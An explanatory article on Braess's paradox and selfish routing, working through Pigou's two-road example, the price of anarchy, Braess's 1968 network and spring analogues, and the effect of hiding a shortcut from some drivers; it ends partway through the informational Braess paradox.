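# Braess's Paradox and the Misdirection of Drivers: When Fewer Roads or Worse Information Shorten Everyone's Journey

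## Why do drivers who each take the fastest route waste time together?

Braess's paradox is that a new road can lengthen every driver's journey, even though nobody has to use it and everybody takes the fastest route available. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published this result in 1968. Journeys can also get shorter when some drivers don't know about a road or receive advice that keeps them off it, sometimes even for those drivers themselves. Both effects depend on a simpler fact, which the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. Drivers who each choose the fastest route can together spend much more time on the road than they need to.

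### Roads, delays and two patterns of traffic

A road network here consists of junctions, the one-way roads between them, and the number of drivers who want to travel from each place to each other place. Every road has a delay function, which gives the travel time for any number of drivers using that road. As more drivers use the road, the travel time may stay the same, as on a wide road with room to spare, or it may rise. Modellers assume that it never falls, since extra cars do not speed up the others.

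Such rules come from measurement. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, fitted one to the main streets of central London. For a street 30 feet wide, the formula gives a moving speed of about 15 miles an hour when 700 vehicles pass in an hour, and 10 miles an hour when about 1,080 do. A mile therefore takes four minutes in the lighter traffic and six in the heavier. Planners now mostly use a curve that the US Bureau of Public Roads proposed:

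$$t = t_0\left[1 + 0.15\left(\frac{x}{c}\right)^4\right]$$

Here $t_0$ is the travel time on the empty road, $x$ the number of drivers and $c$ the road's capacity. The number of drivers can exceed capacity, but delays then grow quickly. At capacity the trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road, and at twice capacity it takes 3.4 times as long as on an empty road. Morandi's *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) lists this curve as the most common one in the literature. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2026) still applies it to the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case with 24 junctions, 76 roads and 360,600 trips.

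Wardrop considered two rules for how traffic might spread itself over the roads, given the delay functions. Under the first, all the routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route would be faster. This is an equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver can get there sooner by switching to another route they know. Under the second, called the system optimum, the average journey time is as small as it can be, and so is the total travel time. Wardrop thought equilibrium quite likely in practice, because traffic should settle down once nobody can gain by switching, though drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road.

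Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, use a single road to explain how traffic settles. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use the road and, at that volume, average 30 miles an hour. If 700 drivers an hour find the road worth taking at that speed, traffic grows and the speed drops. If only 500 do, traffic falls and the speed rises. Traffic holds steady at 600 vehicles an hour only if exactly 600 drivers an hour find the road worth taking at 30 miles an hour.

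### Pigou's two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another every morning by one of two roads. The long road is wide and always takes 60 minutes. The short road is narrow, and its travel time is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 6 minutes if a tenth of them use it, 30 if half do, and 60 if all do.

At equilibrium everyone takes the short road. If 900 drivers took it and 100 did not, it would take 54 minutes, and each of the 100 on the long road could save 6 minutes by switching. The same is true of any other split, because the short road is faster until the last driver joins. All 1,000 drivers therefore spend 60 minutes on the journey, as they would if the short road did not exist.

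If the drivers split evenly, the 500 on the long road still spend 60 minutes, while the 500 on the short road spend 30. The average falls to 45 minutes, and nobody is slower than at equilibrium. If a share $s$ of the drivers takes the short road, the average time in minutes is $60s^2 + 60(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the even split is the system optimum.

The even split does not last if drivers are free to choose. Each of the 500 drivers on the long road would save almost 30 minutes by switching to the short road, which takes half as long. Once enough of them have switched, the short road takes 60 minutes again.

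This reasoning treats a single driver as too small to matter, but one extra car on the short road adds 0.06 minutes, or 3.6 seconds, to the trip. With exactly 1,000 drivers, there is a second stable pattern in which one driver stays on the long road. The short road then takes 59.94 minutes, but it would take 60 if that driver joined, so the driver gains nothing by moving. The difference is trivial and shrinks as the number of drivers grows. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that, as the players become more numerous and each one's share of the traffic goes to zero, the stable patterns of the game with individual players converge to the equilibria of the idealised model. Beckmann and McGuire named exceptions to the assumption that a single driver doesn't matter, such as a large trucking company near its own terminals or an army on the move. Anyone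 who chooses routes for thousands of cars at once is also an exception.

The numbers are a modern addition. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) reprints Pigou's whole passage, a few sentences about the "trouble" of driving a cart along either of two roads. Pigou wanted to show that industries with rising costs produce too much, not to explain traffic. The economist Frank Knight rebutted the argument in 1924, and Pigou dropped the example from the second edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. Transport economists returned to it in the 1950s to study traffic.

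### The delay a driver adds for others

Drivers waste time together because each one slows the others down without bearing that delay. When all 1,000 drivers are on the short road, each trip takes 60 minutes. Each driver also makes the trip 0.06 minutes longer for the 999 others, a delay too small for any of them to notice but almost 60 minutes in total. Sending one driver to the long road would not lengthen that driver's trip and would save the others about an hour between them.

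Drivers have no reason to consider the delay they cause others. They compare their own travel time on each road, which does not include that delay. Most could not work it out even if they wanted to.

If $x$ drivers use a road with delay function $t(x)$, one more driver adds $t(x) + x\,t'(x)$ to the total time, which is their own trip plus a slowdown of $t'(x)$ for each of the $x$ drivers already there. The routes in use have equal values of the first term at equilibrium, and of the whole sum at the system optimum. With 500 drivers on the short road, one more would spend 30 minutes driving and add 30 minutes to the others' combined time. The same driver would also add 60 minutes on the long road, where nobody slows anybody down. Every driver beyond the 500th adds more to the total time on the short road than on the long one.

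### What equilibrium does minimise

One might suppose that if all drivers minimise their own time, they must be minimising something together. They are, but it isn't total time. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, describe the discovery, which Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten published in a book of 1956, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*. They showed that an equilibrium is a pattern of traffic that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

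$$\sum_{a} \int_0^{x_a} t_a(z)\,dz$$

The sum runs over all roads $a$, with $x_a$ drivers on road $a$ and delay function $t_a$. Suppose drivers enter each road one at a time, and we record the road's travel time as each one enters, without correcting earlier entries as the road fills up. The sum is the total of all these entries. Compared with total travel time, it leaves out exactly the delay that drivers add for others.

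Drivers lower this sum whenever they switch to a faster route. A driver who leaves a road that takes 60 minutes for one that takes 54 saves 6 minutes and lowers the sum by the same 6. When no driver can save time by switching, the sum has reached its minimum. Here are the two quantities for Pigou's roads, in minutes per driver.

| Share of drivers on the short road | Time on the short road | Average time | Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's quantity |
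|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 15 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 75% | 45 | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The average turns upward after the halfway point, while the other quantity goes on falling until everyone is on the short road.

Morandi, following an older textbook, remarks that the quantity is only a mathematical construction with no economic meaning. It is still very useful. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, use it to show that an equilibrium always exists, that each road's travel time is the same in every equilibrium, and that a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently even for a large city.

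### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures this waste as the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the total travel time at the system optimum, so a value of 1 means no time is wasted. For Pigou's roads it is 60/45, or 4/3, so drivers spend a third more time than they need to. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019).

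The ratio 4/3 is also the worst possible in any network, however large, whose delay functions are all straight lines. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved this in 2002, and Correa and Stier-Moses give a short version of the proof, which fixes every road's travel time at its equilibrium value. Since all drivers are already on their fastest routes, no rearrangement could lower the total at these fixed times, so the system-optimum pattern's total at these times is at least the equilibrium total. This fixed-time total exceeds the true optimum only because some roads are more crowded at equilibrium, and with straight-line delays the excess is never more than a quarter of the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimum plus a quarter of itself, which makes it at most 4/3 of the optimum. Pigou's example reaches this limit, with 60 = 45 + 15.

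Curved delay functions can waste even more time. If the short road takes 60 minutes times the fourth power of the share of drivers on it, the same power as in the Bureau of Public Roads curve, everyone still ends up on it and spends 60 minutes. The system optimum puts about 67% of the drivers there, where the trip takes 12 minutes, and the average across all drivers drops to 27.9 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 2.15. Higher powers increase it without limit, and according to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), so can delay functions that climb towards infinity as a road nears capacity.

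The price of anarchy also depends on how many people are driving. On the original short road, each driver adds 0.06 minutes. With 500 drivers, everyone takes the short road in 30 minutes at both the equilibrium and the system optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. With 1,000 drivers, it is 4/3. With 2,000, half the drivers use each road at equilibrium and all spend 60 minutes, while the optimum puts 500 on the short road and 1,500 on the long one, so the price of anarchy falls to 8/7.

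The estimated waste in real traffic is smaller than in the worst cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites a calculation for Singapore that puts the ratio of drivers' total travel time to the lowest possible total at 1.11 to 1.22. This is an upper estimate, and the true figure is probably lower, but even a tenth of a city's travel time is many hours. Wardrop also remarked that the gain from the best possible arrangement was not very great in his made-up example with three routes.

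### Less time in total, or less time for everyone

Total travel time can fall without every driver gaining. Helping everyone is a stricter standard, which requires that no driver takes longer than before and at least some take less time. The even split on Pigou's roads barely meets it, because half the drivers save 30 minutes and the other half save nothing. If they took turns, each would average 45 minutes.

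In later versions of Pigou's example, moving some drivers to the long road leaves no one worse off, because that road never slows down. In Pigou's original, the other road does slow down. He wrote that moving a few carts would greatly ease one road while "only slightly increasing the trouble" on the other, so the carts already on that other road would be worse off.

Suppose the short road stays as it was, but the long road takes 30 minutes when empty and up to 60 when all the drivers are on it. At equilibrium, two thirds of the drivers take the short road and every trip lasts 40 minutes. At the system optimum, the drivers split evenly, and the short road takes 30 minutes and the long road 45. The average trip falls to 37.5 minutes, but half the drivers take 5 minutes longer than at equilibrium. Morandi's survey treats this as the main obstacle to putting a system optimum into practice, because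 it can leave some drivers much slower than others making the same trip, and the slower drivers may refuse to follow their assigned routes.

When two roads run side by side and both slow down with traffic, no other split of drivers can make everyone's journey shorter than at equilibrium. Moving drivers off one road puts them on the other, and everyone there then takes longer. A different split can still cut the total travel time. In Braess's network, however, a single change to the roads shortens every driver's journey.

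## How can a new road make every driver slower?

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either junction A or junction B. The route through A has a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the route through B has them in the opposite order. A narrow road takes as many minutes as the number of drivers on it divided by 100, and a wide road always takes 45 minutes.

At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route. Each narrow road then takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes. If 2,100 drivers went through A and 1,900 through B, the trips would take 66 and 64 minutes, and some drivers would switch from A to B. At this stage the even split is also the system optimum, so no other split would reduce total travel time.

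Now the authorities build a one-way shortcut from A to B, so short that its travel time is practically zero. It opens a third route, from Start to A to B to End, which uses both narrow roads and neither wide one. The first driver to try it spends 20 minutes on one narrow road and 20.01 on the other, and arrives almost 25 minutes ahead of everyone else. Other drivers hear about this and switch too. The table shows the trip times in minutes as they switch in equal numbers from the two old routes.

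| Drivers on the shortcut | Trip over the shortcut | Trip by either old route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

By the time 2,500 drivers have switched, the shortcut route takes 65 minutes, the same as everyone's trip before the shortcut opened. Drivers keep switching because the 1,500 left on the old routes need 77.5 minutes. The switching stops when all 4,000 use the shortcut and every trip takes 80 minutes. The narrow roads then carry twice their former traffic, and the wide roads are empty.

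### Why no driver can get out

A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and a wide road takes 45. From A, a driver can reach End in 45 minutes by the wide road, or in at most 40 by the shortcut and the second narrow road. From Start, a driver can reach B in 45 minutes by the wide road, or in at most 40 by the first narrow road and the shortcut. The shortcut route is therefore at least 5 minutes faster than either old route, whatever the other 3,999 drivers do.

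In an ordinary equilibrium, a driver's best route depends on where the others go, but here the shortcut is best whatever they do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither confessed. The drivers could agree to avoid the shortcut and return to 65 minutes, but then any one of them could save almost 25 minutes by breaking the agreement. Closing the shortcut would restore the 65-minute journey in theory, but it is harder to show that a closure has done this in a real city.

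### The best use of the shortcut

As more drivers take the shortcut, the average trip time in the table falls slightly before it rises. The first driver to switch from the route through A to the shortcut saves 25 minutes but makes the second narrow road 0.01 minutes slower for the 2,000 drivers already on it. This adds 20 minutes to their combined time, so the net saving is 5 minutes. Once each narrow road carries 2,250 drivers, switching replaces 45 minutes on the wide road with 22.5 on the narrow one. The driver saves 22.5 minutes and adds 22.5 to the others' combined time, so the net saving is zero. This happens when 500 drivers use the shortcut, which is the system optimum, with an average trip of 64.7 minutes.

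A planner who could assign routes would therefore keep the shortcut open, but only for one driver in eight. Those 500 drivers would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5. Every trip would be shorter than at the 80-minute equilibrium, but most drivers would take 2.5 minutes longer than before the shortcut existed.

However drivers use the shortcut, some of them need more than 65 minutes. Everyone on the shortcut drives on both narrow roads, so the driver counts on the two roads add up to more than 4,000, and at least one road carries more than 2,000. The best use of the shortcut lowers total travel time by about half a percent compared with never building it, and it cannot help everyone unless the drivers take turns.

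### How many drivers it takes

With only 1,000 drivers, the shortcut makes journeys much shorter. The table gives the equilibrium for different numbers of drivers, with times in minutes.

| Drivers | Trip without the shortcut | Trip with the shortcut | Drivers using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 4,000 |
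| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | 4,500 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 3,000 |
| 8,000 | 85 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Without the shortcut, $N$ drivers each need $45 + N/200$ minutes. With it, if $N$ is at most 4,500, they all use it and need $N/50$ minutes, which is longer than before once $N$ passes 3,000. At 4,500 drivers, each narrow road takes 45 minutes, as long as a wide one, and above that some drivers use the wide roads again. Between 4,500 and 9,000 drivers, every trip takes 90 minutes, because each time 100 more drivers arrive, 100 others give up the shortcut, which frees enough room on the narrow roads for the newcomers. From 9,000 drivers on, nobody uses the shortcut, so it makes no difference.

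Braess's paradox therefore occurs when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. It is worst at 4,500, when the new road lengthens the trip from 67.5 minutes to 90. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, showed that in networks of this shape the paradox occurs only within an intermediate range of demand, whose limits depend on the delay functions. A new road could thus help everyone for years, then slow everyone down once the town has grown.

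Braess's paradox assumes the same number of drivers before and after the road opens. This makes it different from induced demand, the extra driving that appears because a road has become faster. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, an article by the transport consultancy Veitch Lister, objects to using the paradox to explain induced demand. The objection is fair, because in the 4,000-driver network the new road slows every driver without attracting any new traffic.

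### A slower shortcut

A shortcut that takes time to drive can also make every trip slower. Gunawardena Lab's *The Braess Paradox* describes two routes, each with a 15-minute road and a bridge that slows down with traffic. With 1,000 cars an hour, each trip takes 20 minutes. When a 7.5-minute road is built between the routes, half the cars use it and every trip lengthens to 22.5 minutes, including trips by drivers who never use the new road.

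In the 4,000-driver network, any shortcut that takes less than 25 minutes makes everyone slower. If the shortcut takes 5 minutes, all the drivers still use it and their trips take 85 minutes, compared with 80 if it takes no time. If it takes 10 minutes, a quarter of the drivers stay on the old routes and trips take 80 minutes again. At 25 minutes, nobody gains by using the shortcut, and trips take 65 minutes, as they did without it.

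### What Braess published in 1968

Braess was 29 when W. Knödel's 1967 seminar in Münster drew him to the problem. *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"* (Nagurney and Boyce, 2005) reports that he knew neither Wardrop's paper nor the book by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten. He therefore worked out both patterns of traffic himself and proved again that an equilibrium minimises the sum of integrals that Beckmann and his co-authors had found. Braess later wrote "Lucky for me!" about this ignorance in the slides for his talk *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*.

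Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated the German paper into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. Its network has the same four junctions as the 4,000-driver network, but every road slows down with traffic. If $x$ is the traffic on a road, the travel time is $10x$ on each of the two narrow roads, $50 + x$ on each of the two wide ones, and $10 + x$ on the link between the routes. Braess gave no units, but $x$ can be read as thousands of cars an hour and the times as minutes.

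Braess calculated travel times at three traffic levels. At a level of 2, every driver uses the new link and the trip takes 52 minutes, compared with 61 without it. At 20, nobody uses the link and the trip takes 160 minutes. At 6, the two old routes take 83 minutes each when the link is closed. When it opens, the new route at first takes only 70 minutes, so drivers switch to it until each of the three routes carries a third of the traffic. All three then take 92 minutes. According to the formulas, the link lengthens trips at traffic levels between 2.58 and 8.89. The increase is largest at about 3.6, where trips go from 70 to 86 minutes.

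Braess defined the best traffic pattern as the one in which the slowest driver's trip is as short as possible, rather than the one with the shortest average trip. In a footnote, he asked whether anyone can be required to accept a long drive to lower the average. Under his definition, no driver has a longer trip in the best pattern than at equilibrium. For a traffic of 6, both definitions give 83 minutes, but in the 4,000-driver network, minimizing the average puts 500 drivers on the shortcut, while Braess's definition leaves it empty.

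Braess also warned in the paper that a simple method planners used to estimate an equilibrium could give the wrong answer. The method puts traffic on the roads in small portions, sends each portion by the route that is fastest at that moment, and never moves it again. It fails for a traffic of 20 because the first portions take the link, which nobody uses at the true equilibrium, and smaller portions do not correct the error. The error is large when 10,000 drivers use the 4,000-driver network. The method puts the first 4,500 on the shortcut and the rest on the old routes, where it gives a trip time of 117.5 minutes instead of the true 95.

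### How much worse it can get

At 4,500 drivers the new trip is 4/3 as long as the old one, and 4/3 is also the upper limit on the price of anarchy when delay functions are straight lines. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that limit, and *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a short argument that applies it to the paradox. After a new road opens, drivers could still travel exactly as they did before, so the system optimum of the enlarged network is no greater than the old total travel time. The new equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of that optimum, and therefore at most 4/3 of the old total. If all drivers make the same trip, they all take equally long, so no driver's journey can grow by more than a third.

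The example reaches the limit at 4,500 drivers because the system optimum there leaves the shortcut empty, so closing the shortcut recovers all the wasted time. At 4,000 drivers, closing it would leave a little waste, because the price of anarchy is 1.237 and the shortcut lengthens the trip by a factor of only 1.231.

A shortcut slows drivers more when delay rises more steeply with traffic. Suppose that the time on each narrow road is 45 minutes times some power of the share of drivers using it. With everyone on the shortcut, the trip takes 90 minutes, whatever the power. Without the shortcut, half the drivers use each narrow road, and the trip takes 67.5 minutes if the power is 1, 56.3 if it is 2 and 47.8 if it is 4. As the power grows, the time on the half-full narrow roads approaches zero, so the trip without the shortcut approaches 45 minutes, half the time it takes with the shortcut.

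When all drivers share one origin and one destination, a single new road can at most double their travel time, and Braess's four junctions are enough to produce that worst case. *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing* (Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2011) proves this and, more generally, that closing $k$ roads shortens the trip by a factor of at most $k + 1$. Roughgarden built networks that reach this limit for every $k$. In the one with six junctions, closing two roads cuts every trip to a third of its original time. This example depends on roads that have no delay with two thirds of a unit of traffic but are badly jammed with one unit.

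Few real roads behave like that. If delay grows no faster than the fourth power of traffic, as in the Bureau of Public Roads curve, the price of anarchy is at most about 2.15. By the same argument as before, closing any number of roads then cannot shorten the trip by more than that factor.

The limits apply only when all drivers make the same trip. With two groups of drivers who have different origins and destinations, Lin and colleagues found networks in which one added road raises the groups' travel times from 0 and 1 to two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before). Larger networks of this kind give later numbers in the sequence, so the delay grows exponentially with network size. This is possible in the model but should not be expected in a real town.

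The limit is lower for street grids. Lu and Miller (2026), in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, studied one-way grids in which every street has the same straight-line delay function and traffic travels between opposite corners. On a large square grid, a new link can lengthen the trip by a factor of at most about 1.207, and this limit rises towards 4/3 only as the grid becomes long and thin. They also proved that the most harmful link has no delay of its own. This agrees with the four-junction network, where a 5-minute shortcut is worse than an instantaneous one for 4,000 drivers but cannot lengthen the trip by a factor of 4/3 for any number of drivers.

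### A link that slows one group and helps nobody

In all these examples, each extra car slows the road a little. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov and the economist André de Palma proposed a different rule, in which the travel time on a road stays the same until traffic reaches a fixed capacity, the most cars that can pass in an hour. Once a road is full, a queue forms, and the wait can be any length.

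In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) work through their own example with three junctions. Each hour, 1,500 cars leave junction 1 and another 1,500 leave junction 2, all heading for junction 3. The direct road from 1 to 3 takes 60 minutes, and the road from 2 to 3 takes 30. Each road can carry 2,000 cars an hour, so there are no queues.

A new 15-minute road from junction 1 to junction 2 gives the first group another route to junction 3, which takes 15 + 30 = 45 minutes when there is no queue. The road from 2 to 3 has room for only 500 more cars an hour. If more than 500 an hour divert, a queue forms there and grows until the wait reaches 15 minutes. The route through junction 2 then takes 60 minutes, the same as the direct road, so nobody else has a reason to divert.

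The first group still needs 60 minutes. The second group, which doesn't need the new road, now waits in the queue as well and takes 45 minutes instead of 30. That adds 375 hours of driving time for every hour of traffic. Only half of the drivers are slower, so this is not Braess's paradox in the strict sense. But closing the new road would save each driver in the second group 15 minutes without slowing the first.

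The new road carries 500 cars an hour, which is exactly the number a planner would choose. If those 500 could use it without a queue, each would save 15 minutes and nobody would lose any time, so all the wasted time is spent queuing. The queue deters more drivers from taking the new route, but it also delays the drivers from junction 2.

### Springs and strings

The same effect can occur without drivers, so selfishness, shortsightedness or a failure to communicate can't fully explain it. *Paradoxical behaviour of mechanical and electrical networks* (Cohen and Horowitz, 1991) describes it in a device made of springs and strings. A spring hangs from a support, a short string hangs from the spring, a second spring hangs from the string, and a weight hangs from the second spring. Two longer safety strings hang slack, one from the support to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom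 of the upper spring to the weight.

Each spring has zero length when unloaded and stretches one metre per newton of force. The weight pulls with half a newton, the linking string is 0.375 metres long and each safety string is one metre long. Both springs carry the whole weight, so each stretches to half a metre, and the weight hangs 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.375 metres below the support.

If someone cuts the linking string, the weight rises. The safety strings tighten, leaving two separate paths from the support to the weight, each with one spring and one string. Each path carries half the weight, so each spring stretches to only 0.25 metres, and the weight hangs 1.25 metres below the support. The University of Maryland has a version of this device in its collection of physics demonstrations.

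Force stands for traffic and length for travel time. The springs correspond to the narrow roads, the safety strings to the wide ones, and the linking string to the shortcut. Cutting the linking string raises the weight if the string is between 0.25 and 0.75 metres long, and raises it most at 0.5 metres. The largest ratio Cohen and Horowitz found is again 4/3, for a weight of one newton and a linking string of no length, where the weight hangs 2 metres below the support before the cut and 1.5 metres below it after.

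No part of the device chooses a path, but the forces settle where they minimise the same sum that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found for traffic, with force in place of drivers. Each string adds its full length times the force on it. Each spring adds only half of that product, because it was shorter while the force was building up. The link lowers the sum from 0.5625 to 0.4375, as an extra path always does if it changes anything. How far down the weight hangs depends on a different sum, in which the springs count in full, and the link raises that sum from 0.625 to 0.6875. Dividing by the weight of half a newton gives the 1.25 and 1.375 metres.

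The equilibrium on the 4,000-driver network minimises a quantity that counts the full 45 minutes on a wide road but only half the travel time on a narrow one. The shortcut lets drivers exchange wide roads for narrow ones. When it opens, this quantity falls from 55 to 40 minutes per driver, while the actual trip rises from 65 minutes to 80.

The mismatch disappears if there are only springs, or only roads whose delay is proportional to traffic, with no fixed part. Every term then counts half, so equilibrium minimises exactly half the total travel time, and an additional road can only lower that total or leave it unchanged. Lu and Miller prove this for traffic, and Cohen and Horowitz cite the corresponding result for electrical circuits made only of ordinary resistors. Their circuit also needs Zener diodes, which hold a fixed voltage whatever the current, and adding a path to it raises the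 voltage from 1.25 to 1.375 volts. Most roads have a fixed part, since even an empty road takes time to drive, but the paradox also needs a link between two routes, which many networks lack.

Braess noticed that the minimised quantity depends on the assumption that any two drivers on a road delay each other equally. A truck, however, delays a car more than the car delays the truck. He wrote that once the model treats trucks and cars as separate groups, an equilibrium in general no longer minimises any such quantity, although all the routes in use still take equally long.

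## Can misdirecting some drivers save time for everyone, themselves included?

When all 4,000 drivers know about the shortcut, every trip takes 80 minutes, and closing it would bring every trip back to 65. The authorities could instead leave the shortcut open but omit it from some drivers' maps. This is a simple case of misdirection, which means leaving some drivers with a false or incomplete picture of the fastest route. It can shorten every trip, including those of the drivers with incomplete maps, but only if there are enough of these drivers and they spread over both of the old routes.

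### Hiding the shortcut

Let $m$ drivers know every road except the shortcut, while the other $4{,}000 - m$ know them all. The informed drivers all take the shortcut because it is at least 5 minutes faster than either old route, whatever anyone else does. The misdirected drivers split evenly between the routes through A and B, because if more of them took one route, it would be slower and some would switch to the other.

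Each informed driver uses both narrow roads, and each misdirected driver uses one narrow road and one 45-minute wide road. Each narrow road therefore carries $4{,}000 - m/2$ drivers and takes $40 - m/200$ minutes. An informed driver's trip takes $80 - m/100$ minutes, and a misdirected driver's trip takes $85 - m/200$ minutes.

| Misdirected drivers | Informed driver's trip | Misdirected driver's trip | Average trip |
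|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 500 | 75 | 82.5 | 75.9 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 4,000 | – | 65 | 65 |

Total travel time starts to fall with the first misdirected driver. That driver's trip grows from 80 minutes to 85, but one narrow road becomes 0.01 minutes faster for almost 4,000 others, saving them 40 minutes in total. The net saving is 35 minutes.

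The misdirected drivers all lose time until there are 1,000 of them. With 500, each loses 2.5 minutes while each informed driver saves 5. With 1,000, the misdirected drivers are back at 80 minutes and the informed ones save 10, so nobody is worse off. Above 1,000, every driver gains.

The total time is $320{,}000 - 35m + m^2/200$ minutes, which is lowest when $m$ is 3,500. This is the system optimum, with 500 drivers on the shortcut, but nobody assigns routes, and each driver takes the fastest one they know. Compared with the 80-minute equilibrium, each misdirected driver saves 12.5 minutes and each informed driver saves 35.

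The comparison with 80 minutes favors the planner, because no misdirected driver does better than the 65 minutes that everyone needed before the shortcut opened. Hiding the road from 3,500 drivers removes most of the delay that its opening caused them, but the delay disappears completely only if nobody uses the road.

Misdirected drivers save time themselves only if the planner misdirects enough of them. With $N$ drivers in all, up to 4,500, the number misdirected must exceed $9{,}000 - 2N$. With 3,500 drivers, it must exceed 2,000. With 3,000 drivers, it would have to exceed the total, so misdirection can't help those it misleads. With 4,500 drivers, the threshold is zero, because the narrow roads are then as slow as the wide ones, and the first driver misdirected away from the shortcut loses no time.

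In heavier traffic, hiding the shortcut from some drivers leaves no one worse off. With 6,000 drivers, every trip takes 90 minutes when everyone knows about the shortcut, and half the drivers use the old routes anyway. Hiding the shortcut from 3,000 drivers changes nothing, because the other 3,000 still use it. Each additional misdirected driver shortens every trip. With 4,000 misdirected, informed drivers take 80 minutes and misdirected drivers take 85.

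### Sending them all the same way

The misdirected drivers split evenly on their own because they knew both old routes and could compare them. A navigation app might instead send them all through A by telling them that the route through B is blocked. All 4,000 drivers then leave Start by the same narrow road, which takes 40 minutes, and the misdirected ones finish on the wide road, which takes another 45. Their trip takes 85 minutes however many of them there are, so misdirection never saves them time.

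The informed drivers still need $80 - m/100$ minutes. The average trip falls at first, to 72.3 minutes with 1,750 misdirected drivers, then rises again. With 3,500 misdirected, the 500 informed drivers arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 85, so the average is back at 80. Misdirecting more than that makes the average trip longer than with no misdirection, and if the app sends everyone through A, everyone needs 85 minutes.

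This happens because a driver who goes through A instead of over the shortcut still uses the narrow road out of Start and relieves only the narrow road into End. Other drivers who go through A don't use that second road, so they gain only from drivers who go through B, who in turn gain only from those who go through A. If $a$ misdirected drivers go through A and $b$ through B, the trip through A takes $85 - b/100$ minutes and the trip through B takes $85 - a/100$. Both groups beat 80 minutes only if each has more than 500 drivers. With 1,500 through A and 300 through B, the larger group needs 82 minutes and the smaller one 70.

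The false report about B is also a bigger lie than hiding the shortcut. With everyone going through A, the route through B would take $85 - m/100$ minutes, so a misdirected driver who ignored the report and took it would arrive sooner. The planner must then hide two facts, and the one about B is harder to hide because drivers already know that road.

### Drivers who find out

Even with the fairest split, each misdirected driver would save $5 + m/200$ minutes by learning the truth. That is 10 minutes when 1,000 drivers are misdirected, the point where misdirection begins to help everyone, and 22.5 minutes at the system optimum of 3,500, so the incentive to look for a better route more than doubles.

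Suppose 3,500 drivers don't know about the shortcut and each needs 67.5 minutes, and then 500 of them hear about it. Those 500 now need 50 minutes. The 3,000 who haven't heard need 70, and the drivers who knew all along need 50 instead of 45. The news keeps spreading because each driver who hears it saves time by switching. By the time 2,250 of the 3,500 have heard, the shortcut takes 67.5 minutes, the same as their original trip, while the 1,250 who still don't know need almost 79. Those drivers can still save about 11 minutes by finding out. Once they all have, everyone needs 80 minutes again.

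A driver who knows about the shortcut gains nothing by ignoring it, since it is always the faster choice. The misdirected pattern is an equilibrium only in the sense that no driver can arrive sooner by a route they know, and it lasts only while drivers are unaware of the shortcut. A planner who relies on a secret road therefore has to hide it from thousands of people who make the same trip every morning.

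### When learning of a road makes the trip longer

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) presents a general theory of such cases. Drivers are divided into groups, and each group can use only routes made up entirely of roads it knows. In what the paper calls an information-constrained Wardrop equilibrium, every route that a group uses is at least as fast as any other route it knows. Travel times may differ between groups, as they do for the informed and misdirected drivers.

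Such an equilibrium always exists, and if there is more than one, the travel time on each road is the same in all of them. The proof uses the sum of integrals that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found. Drivers with incomplete maps minimise the same sum, but only over the traffic patterns that their maps allow.

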